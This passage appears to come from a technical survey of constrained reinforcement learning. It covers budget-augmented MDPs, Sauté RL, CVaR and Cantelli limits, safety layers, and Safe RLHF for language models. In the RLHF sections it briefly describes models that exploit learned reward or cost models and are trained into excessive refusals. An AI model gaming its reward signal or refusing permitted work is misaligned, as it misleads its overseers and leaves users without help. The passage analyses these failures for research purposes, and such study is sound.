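As in the earlier example of a machine at one of two sites, limiting the expected cost is reasonable if only the total matters, as with the wear on a fleet's tyres or the average delay of messages, but not for injuries. It also fails when damage begins at a certain level. Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, compare two policies whose costs have the same mean but different variances. If costs follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 and the system breaks above 50, it breaks in fewer than one in a million runs when the standard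 deviation is 5, but in 2.3% of runs when the standard deviation is 12.5.

Training can produce such an uneven split even when the system is deterministic. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained policies to balance a double pendulum in a task where reward and cost conflict. The policies trained with CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian pursued reward from some starting positions and avoided cost from others. Their average costs met the limit, but the costs of single runs varied widely.

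### Making the remaining allowance part of the state

The strictest limit on a total holds almost surely, meaning in every run except for a set of runs with probability zero. As described earlier, Piunovskiy turned problems with this kind of limit into ordinary MDPs in 2006 by adding the remaining allowance to the state. He assigned an infinite loss to any run that exceeds its limit, so the method needs no multiplier.

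For a fixed number of steps without discounting, the best expected reward from step $t$ onwards, in state $s$ with allowance $b$, satisfies

$$v_t(s,b) = \max_a\Big\{ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}\big(s',\, b-c(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $v$ is minus infinity whenever the allowance is negative. One solves this equation backwards from the last step, as in any finite-horizon MDP.

Suppose a machine runs for three steps. Before each step, the operator learns whether demand is high or low, which are equally likely. Going fast has a cost of 1 and earns 10 when demand is high and 6 when it is low. Going slow earns 4 at no cost. The total cost may not exceed 1, so the machine can go fast only once. The table gives the best expected reward from each situation:

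| Steps left | Allowance used up | Allowance of 1, high demand | Allowance of 1, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 (go fast) | 6 (go fast) |
| 2 | 8 | 14 (go fast) | 12 (go slow) |
| 3 | 12 | 18 (go fast) | 17 (go slow) |

At the last step, an unused allowance has no value, so the machine goes fast whatever the demand and earns 8 on average. With two steps left and low demand, waiting is better because it earns 4 now and an average of 8 later, while going fast earns 6 now and 4 later. The operator should therefore wait for high demand until the last step. This plan earns 17.5 on average.

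If the limit of 1 applied only to the expected cost, the best policy would go fast in two thirds of high-demand steps and earn a reward of 18, which is 0.5 more than under the stricter limit. But it would go fast more than once in 26% of runs.

The allowance has to be part of the state, because an operator who knows only the step and the demand can't tell whether the machine has already gone fast. To be sure of staying within the limit, this operator must reserve one fixed step for going fast, and earns only 16.

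Piunovskiy proves that, under continuity conditions, some optimal policy is deterministic once it can depend on the time and the accumulated cost. This removes the objection to random decisions, but tracking the accumulated cost makes the problem larger. With 1,000 states and 101 possible levels of remaining allowance, the table has 101,000 entries for each step. A second limit, also with 101 levels, raises this to about 10 million.

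Piunovskiy warns that often no policy can satisfy the limit. If the machine has a 0.1% chance per step of a breakdown that costs 2, whatever the operator does, every policy breaks the limit with positive probability, even though the breakdowns add only 0.006 to the expected cost. Such limits work best for allocating a resource, where the operator knows how much each action will use. In his example, a server can work faster at a fixed extra cost. When that cost isn't discounted, the only optimal policy is to work fast whenever a customer is present and the allowance permits it.

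### Sauté RL

Sootla and colleagues applied the same technique to deep reinforcement learning. They trace it to a control method that Daryin and Kurzhanski published in 2005 for systems with known equations. Their own method, Sauté (short for "safety augmented"), adds the remaining allowance to the policy network's observations and replaces the reward with a fixed penalty at every step after the allowance runs out. Since this only changes the simulated environment, any standard learning algorithm can train the policy.

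A deep learning program can't use an infinite penalty, so the guarantee is only approximate. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows, if costs are bounded and the system satisfies mild continuity conditions. With any finite penalty, a small risk may still be worth taking. If the total penalty for a violation is 1,000, for example, a 0.1% chance of one is worth taking for any extra reward above 1. On the double pendulum, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more of them, probably for numerical reasons.

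The experiments used five training runs per method and 100 test runs of each trained policy. On a pendulum task with a limit of 30, three standard algorithms kept every test run within the limit when they used the device, while Lagrangian methods and CPO did not. This is strong evidence of an improvement, but 500 runs without a violation are compatible with a violation probability of about 0.6%. In Safety Gym, a few runs exceeded the limit. The average reward was lower than with TRPO-Lagrangian, mainly because in a few runs the robot gave up the task to stay safe.

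As in the three-step example, removing the allowance from the network's input on the double pendulum made the policy leave much of its allowance unused and earn less reward. Including the allowance also lets an operator change the limit without retraining. Policies trained with random limits between 5 and 100 worked well when tested at 40 and 80.

The method does not prevent violations during training. Sootla and colleagues did not test it with several limits, and they note that a Lagrangian method may need less data because its state is smaller.

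### Limits on the worst runs

When no policy can keep every run safe, a designer can limit how often runs go wrong, or how badly. For the total cost $C$ of a run, a probability limit requires

$$\Pr(C > d) \le \varepsilon.$$

A limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, requires

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(C) = \min_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big\} \le d.$$

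CVaR is the average cost of the worst share $\varepsilon$ of runs. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the robot that is unsafe throughout 2.5% of its episodes satisfies the probability limit, however bad those episodes are. But half of its worst 5% of episodes have a cost of 1,000 and the other half have none, so its CVaR is 500, twenty times the limit. Any policy that satisfies a CVaR limit also satisfies the corresponding probability limit.

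Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, derived the gradient of the Lagrangian for both kinds of limit and used it in policy gradient and actor-critic algorithms. For CVaR, the algorithm again adds an allowance to the state, but it starts at $\eta$ instead of the cost limit. If a run exceeds the allowance, the algorithm subtracts the excess, multiplied by $\lambda/\varepsilon$, from the reward at the end of the run. It learns the policy, $\eta$ and the multiplier $\lambda$ together.

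Rare events make these quantities hard to estimate. If 2% of runs exceed the limit and each update uses 30 runs, 55% of updates include no violation. Kim and Oh avoid this difficulty by assuming that total costs follow a bell curve. CVaR is then the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 2.06 for $\varepsilon = 5\%$, and the program can estimate both from all runs. They use this formula in a trust-region update like CPO's and report 1.93 times the performance of other safe methods, with all constraints satisfied. But the assumption can be badly wrong. For the robot with 2.5% unsafe episodes, the formula gives a CVaR of 347 instead of 500.

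Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, also use only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, but without assuming a bell curve. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of a high cost for every distribution with a given mean and variance. It guarantees the probability limit if

$$\mu \le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\,\sigma^2 \le (d-\mu)^2.$$

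For $\varepsilon = 2\%$, the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, compared with about two for a bell curve. If the limit is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, the mean cost can be at most 30.

Their algorithm, Canary, adds this condition to CPO's update. To learn the variance, it needs the expected square of the total cost. If a run has already accumulated a cost of $y$, a further cost of $c$ raises the square by $2yc+c^2$, so the accumulated cost must be part of the state here too.

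Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on a four-legged ant with a limited battery, a version of Safety Gym's easier Goal task, and a grid with icy squares. At most 2% of runs were allowed to exceed the cost limit. They trained each method 30 times per task. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs over the limit, the percentage of trained policies that met the 2% requirement, and the reward, all from the second half of training:

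| Method | Ant with battery | Point, Goal | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 69.4, 0, 1,321 | 51.2, 0, 69.0 | 30.8, 0, 1.00 |
| CPO, probability limit | 3.0, 0, 203 | 6.0, 0, 12.1 | 4.1, 7, 0.96 |
| CPPO, CVaR limit | 4.8, 3, 48 | 4.5, 47, 7.3 | 35.4, 0, 1.00 |
| CVaR-CPO, CVaR limit | 3.8, 0, 123 | 1.5, 87, 6.4 | 2.0, 53, 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2, 100, 81 | 1.1, 87, 4.0 | 1.6, 87, 0.67 |

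Canary had the fewest violations in all three tasks, but it kept only about 6% of PPO's reward in the first two. On Goal, CVaR-CPO met the requirement just as often and earned more reward. With the ant, CPO missed the requirement by only one percentage point and earned two and a half times as much as Canary. With a target slightly below 2%, CPO might have met the requirement and kept most of that advantage.

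With the ant and on Goal, every trained policy ended up violating Canary's own condition, which requires the mean cost to be at least seven standard deviations from the limit. The median distance was 6.1 standard deviations for the ant and 5.0 for Goal. These policies still met the probability limit in most cases because Cantelli's inequality allows for much worse distributions than the actual ones. Canary's success therefore doesn't come from meeting its condition. The paper's bound on violations during training doesn't explain it either, because the bound is infinite for undiscounted costs, which the experiments used.

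The results do count against the bell curve. At those distances, it predicts violation rates of around one in a billion for the ant and one in ten million for Goal. The actual rates were about two million times higher for the ant and 30,000 times higher for Goal.

### Limits in every state

Some limits must hold at all times, such as the maximum temperature in a data centre or the range of a robot's joints. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) wanted to enforce such limits throughout training. CPO's guarantee was not enough because it concerns expected costs, so they added a "safety layer" that corrects each action before the system carries it out.

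The layer relies on a learned model of a measured quantity $h$, such as temperature or position. The model predicts its next value as

$$h(s') \approx h(s) + g(s)^\top a,$$

where a small neural network computes $g(s)$, the effect of each component of the action. If the policy proposes an action $\mu(s)$, the layer finds the closest action whose predicted value is within the limit $d$:

$$a = \mu(s) - \lambda\,g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{h(s)+g(s)^\top\mu(s)-d}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big\}.$$

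Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier for a single decision, and the program can compute it directly. Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9 and $g$ is 0.1. A proposed velocity of 1 would take the ball to 0.95. The formula gives $\lambda = 5$ and lowers the velocity to 0.5, which takes the ball exactly to 0.9.

Dalal and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They then tested the layer on two ball tasks and two spaceship tasks, with ten training runs each, and recorded no violations. Penalties for approaching a wall did not prevent violations at any of the six margins they tried. The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the layer, because without it most episodes ended early at a wall.

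The count of zero excludes the random episodes that produced the data. Those episodes ended whenever the system crossed a limit. The formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. The limits included some slack, with the ball's limit set at 0.9, well short of the real boundary at 1.

Slack is necessary because the model predicts only one step ahead. A car at 20 metres per second that can slow down by 5 metres per second each second needs 40 metres to stop. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the layer reacts only about 2 metres before the limit, too late for braking to prevent a crash. Dalal and colleagues therefore restrict the method to systems whose actions have fairly short-term consequences. Even there, safety depends on an accurate model, and a similar linear correction later failed for a simulated four-legged ant in the GUARD benchmark.

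A Lyapunov function, a tool from control theory, can account for later steps. In this setting it is a function $L$ such that, in every state, the policy's actions satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\,L(s')\big] \le L(s).$$

Applying the inequality repeatedly along a run shows that the expected discounted cost from any state $s$ is at most $L(s)$, so the policy is feasible if $L$ is at most the cost limit at the starting state. For the fast-or-slow machine with a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 25 on the discounted total, we can set $L = 25$. The inequality becomes $p + 0.99\times 25 \le 25$, so the machine may go fast with probability at most 0.25.

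Chow, Nachum and colleagues applied this idea to CMDPs in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018). One can construct $L$ from a policy already known to be safe by adding the policy's unused allowance to its expected cost. The condition then applies in each state separately, but it still limits an expected cost. Sootla and colleagues object that methods from control theory assume a lot, for example that the designer already knows part of how the system behaves or has a safe policy to start from.

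### A multiplier for every state

In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) define $F(s)$ as the discounted number of unsafe steps that follow state $s$, and require it to be zero for every possible starting state. A second network learns a separate multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state, much like the state-dependent multiplier for torque described earlier. The method does not need a safe policy or a model at the start.

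Earlier multiplier networks were unstable. Changing a network's parameters to raise the penalty inside a hazard also raises it in nearby safe states, and later updates can erase penalties that are still necessary. Zhang and colleagues instead compute a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{0,\ \lambda(s)+\rho\,F(s)\},$$

and train the network to match it. They also add a squared penalty with weight $\rho$, the augmented Lagrangian from the theory of the last iterate, which responds to violations without waiting for the multiplier.

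They compared the method with seven others on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. The method had the best overall combination of reward and cost. The plain multiplier and the earlier multiplier network oscillated strongly, while PID control was steadier but often got less reward. All the Lagrangian methods used the same learning algorithm, so the differences between them probably come from the multipliers. The learned multipliers make physical sense. As the robot's speed increases, they rise around an obstacle, because braking takes longer, and fall inside it, because the robot will soon be out again.

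In practice, Zhang and colleagues relax the limit on $F(s)$ from 0 to 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies. This also avoids a problem in the GUARD benchmark, where the limit was 0 and a multiplier could therefore only rise. But the relaxed limit permits, for example, a 10% chance that the next step is unsafe, so it again limits an expected cost, though separately in each state.

The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the policies is optimal, but only if $F$ is convex in the policy. Avoiding obstacles breaks this assumption because a robot can safely pass on the left or on the right, but the average of the two actions takes it straight into the obstacle. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the navigation tasks in the paper's experiments.

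## Constrained training of language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This can be treated as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. The prompt is the starting state, and the complete answer is a run.

Developers use this description in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. They usually also penalize KL divergence from the original model, so that the text does not drift too far.

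Most reward models assume that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $\sigma(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))$, where $R(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change it. A limit on the score therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point.

### Safe RLHF

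In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a language model as a CMDP, with helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost. Being helpful often conflicts with avoiding harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. The annotators then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking. Separate questions were therefore easier to answer, but the safety data remained noisy.

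The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safety labels. If $y_w$ is the more harmful of two answers and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe answer and $-1$ for a safe one, it minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w C(x,y_w))+\log\sigma(s_l C(x,y_l))\big].$$

The first term puts the two answers in the right order. The second pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This works like an added comparison between each answer and an imaginary one with a cost of zero. A cost of 2 then means an 88% probability that the answer is unsafe, and a cost of −3 means a 5% probability.

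Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost over prompts and answers. Their multiplier update is

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k-d),$$

where $\bar C_k$ is a moving average of the cost. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but it also makes a small multiplier slow to react. With $\alpha=0.04$, as in the later rounds, and an average cost 2 above the limit, the multiplier takes about 13 updates to rise from 0.5 to 1, but about 1,200 to rise from 0.01 to 0.5.

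The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that follows instructions but often gives harmful answers. It had three rounds, each with new prompts, new human judgements and newly trained reward and cost models:

| Round | Cost limit | Cost model: correct rankings | Cost model: correct safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| 2 | −3 | 76.1% | 84.5% |
| 3 | −3 | 74.2% | 85.9% |

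The share of answers to the evaluation prompts that annotators labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Its gains in Elo rating over Alpaca-7B correspond to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new data, so they do not measure the effect of the constraint alone. A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, very low and very high penalties sacrificed one goal for the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but did worse than the learned multiplier.

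### What the cost limit measures

In the classical applications, limits were measured in units such as watts, staff hours or miles of poor road. A limit of −3 on a cost model's score has no physical unit. The score is roughly the logarithm of the odds that an answer is unsafe, but this reading is unreliable because, from the second round, Dai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pulls all scores towards zero. The same limit can therefore be stricter with one cost model than with another. A designer has to find it by experiment, much like a penalty, rather than look it up in a regulation.

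More than 5% of answers can be unsafe even when the average score is −3. If half the answers score −10 and half score 4, the average is −3, but the cost model gives each answer that scores 4 a 98% probability of being unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". They started with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer.

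The paper's own method replaces $C$ with $\max\{0,C\}$, so safe answers can no longer offset unsafe ones, and the number of unsafe answers fell. But the average of $\max\{0,C\}$ is never negative, so under the paper's formula the multiplier can never decrease, as in the robot benchmark with a cost limit of zero.

The average also depends on which prompts the designer includes. Suppose a model's answers have an average cost of −6 on ordinary prompts and 3 on prompts that try to provoke harm. If a fifth of the prompts are of the second kind, the average is −4.2, within a limit of −3. If half are, the average is −1.5, and the same model exceeds the limit. Dai and colleagues changed the mix in every round because the model soon handled most of the original safety prompts well, and from the second round they added prompts from their own attacks on it. The classical theory treats the starting distribution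 as part of the problem's definition, but users determine the distribution for a released model, and some look for prompts on which the model fails.

Finally, the cost is an estimate, and training can exploit its errors. Hand-written costs can leave out a danger, as the developers of Safety Gym acknowledged in 2019. A learned cost can also be wrong about dangers it is supposed to cover. If the cost model scores a harmful but helpful answer as safe, that answer earns a high reward at a low cost, so training makes such answers more likely. Scoring safe answers as harmful can instead push training toward refusals, which easily get a low cost. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives examples of answers that exploit a learned reward model by being too wordy or too cautious.

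Dai and colleagues reduced this problem by training new cost models on answers from the latest language model. The 2.45% figure is also fairly convincing because it comes from human labels rather than the cost model. Later studies do not always collect new labels. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trains with reward and cost models that Dai's group published, so it inherits those models' errors.

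### Limits against reward-model over-optimisation

Reward models have the same weakness. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the reward model's score usually keeps rising during training, while the quality people would perceive rises at first and then often falls. One remedy is to stop training early, but *The Perfect Blend* points out that a single stopping point works poorly across several tasks because each reward model may have its own flaws.

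Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, gave each reward its own limit. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They first trained the model on each reward alone and recorded the reward score at which an independent evaluation began to fall, which they call the proxy point.

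The two rewards are correlated, so the best pair of scores differs from the two separate proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues estimated it by fitting a surface to the results of several runs. Their most successful method then solves

$$\max_\pi\; -D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_i(\pi)=\theta_i \quad\text{for each reward } i,$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\theta_i$ is the target for reward $i$. It thus looks for the model closest to the original that reaches both targets. Because the constraints are equalities, their multipliers can be negative. If a score rises past its target, the program starts to penalise the reward that it had been encouraging.

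This method and a variant with $V_i\ge\theta_i$ scored better in evaluation than PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The equality method was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Maximising the weighted rewards under upper limits did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

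Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the method depends on finding the right targets. A search that adjusts the targets during a single run also worked well, although it too needs repeated access to the independent evaluation. That evaluation averaged automatic measures of vocabulary and variety, chosen because human ratings are expensive. The study therefore shows that limits can prevent over-optimisation against a known measure, but it does not test whether they keep a reward model's scores consistent with human ratings.

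### How the KL penalty changes the problem

The KL penalty breaks ties between policies, as the entropy term does in the theory of the last iterate. For a penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy at a given multiplier has an explicit formula:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Suppose the original policy for the fast-or-slow machine goes fast half the time, and $\beta=1$. With a multiplier of about 7.1, the formula gives a 0.25 probability of going fast, so finding the right multiplier is enough to find the right policy.

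Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find the Lagrange multiplier before training. Because the dual function is smooth and convex and has a closed form, they can minimise it first and then train the language model once with a fixed penalty. This avoids repeatedly updating the policy and multiplier, which they describe as computationally demanding and often unstable.

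*Safe RLHF* reported better results with a learned multiplier than with any of seven fixed penalties. In theory, a well-chosen fixed penalty should do as well. Either the right value was not among the seven, or the changing multiplier helped the network to train.

The formula assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) argues that a neural network may not be able to reach the exact optimum. It proposes optimistic updates of the kind described earlier, but its proof that they converge to an optimal solution makes the same assumption about the policy.

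*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged. The model generates several answers, and the method picks the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ for this choice among complete answers comes from a constrained problem that limits average cost. The method is only a heuristic when it steers each token separately.

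### Limits on length, correctness and format

Models that reason step by step often write far more than they need to, which makes them slow and expensive to run. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) maximises the share of correct answers subject to a limit on average length. Length is easy to measure and has a natural unit, the token, so it resembles a classical CMDP cost more than harmfulness does.

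The training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The standard Lagrangian cost would be $(L-B)/B$, where $L$ is the length of an answer and $B$ is the limit. In practice, this cost led to extremely short answers.

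Part of the problem is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If all the answers in a group are correct, their scores differ only by $\lambda$ times the difference in length cost, so the division cancels $\lambda$ and the multiplier no longer affects how strongly length is penalized. Correct answers of 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 tokens get the same advantages, from 1.34 down to −1.34, whether the multiplier is 0.01 or 1.

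LACONIC therefore uses the cost $\max\{0,(L-B)/B\}$ for the policy, where $L$ is the answer's length and $B$ is the limit. The policy isn't rewarded for shortening answers already within the limit, while the multiplier still responds to the average length. Liu and colleagues also cap the multiplier at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, so that a wrong short answer never scores higher than a correct long one. Training can't enforce the limit if doing so requires a multiplier above this cap.

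They tested the method on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with a limit of 2,000 tokens. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.06% | 5,176 |
| GRPO without a length cost | 48.40% | 3,484 |
| Fixed length penalty (Efficient-Reasoning) | 47.19% | 3,277 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.71% | 2,819 |
| L1-Max | 45.42% | 2,231 |
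| LACONIC | 50.28% | 2,462 |

LACONIC halved the length of answers with little loss of accuracy. On a second model, with a limit of 1,500 tokens, it cut the length by 71% and lowered accuracy from 46.71% to 44.63%. Even GRPO without a length cost shortened the answers considerably, probably because training cut them off at about 4,000 tokens.

The average of 2,462 exceeds the limit of 2,000 because the limit applied to the training prompts. On MATH, one of the four benchmarks, the average was 1,556, but on the harder AIME problems it was 3,976, almost twice the limit. The paper also proves that, under idealised conditions, clipping the cost lowers the share of correct answers by at most $B/L_{\max}$. With these settings, the bound is about 50 percentage points, nearly the model's whole accuracy, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

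*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead minimizes answer length while keeping performance above a given level. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) does the same with three constraints, on correctness, format and whether the answer is a whole number. It tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on school mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% correctly when trained with the new method, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, an earlier way to combine several goals. PPO with ordinary multipliers reached 89.1%, but it gave longer answers and needed a critic, which takes a lot of computing resources to train for a large model.

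### Guarantees and use in practice

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) adds the familiar objection that Lagrangian guarantees hold only for an average over policies. It replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. In the fast-or-slow example, any penalty above 6 makes 0.25 the best probability of going fast, so the designer only needs to choose a high enough number. The method still relies on a learned cost model, and the limit still applies to an average.

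*Safe RLHF* treats each answer separately, but other work extends the formalism to whole conversations. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) models a conversation as a discounted CMDP without a fixed end and proves global convergence for two algorithms that learn from human feedback without a reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that such algorithms also have to run slightly altered policies to collect the feedback, and requires these policies to meet the limits too. This returns to CPO's original aim of staying safe throughout training.

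None of these works reports that a major developer trains its released models with explicit limits on harm. Dai and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic used prompts from deliberate attacks in RLHF, and they cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of setting the weights between rewards and costs by hand. It is common, however, to limit how far a model may move from its starting point, whether or not the change is harmful. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the weight of the KL penalty, which discourages such movement, effectively acts as a Lagrange multiplier when the program raises it whenever the divergence exceeds a set value.
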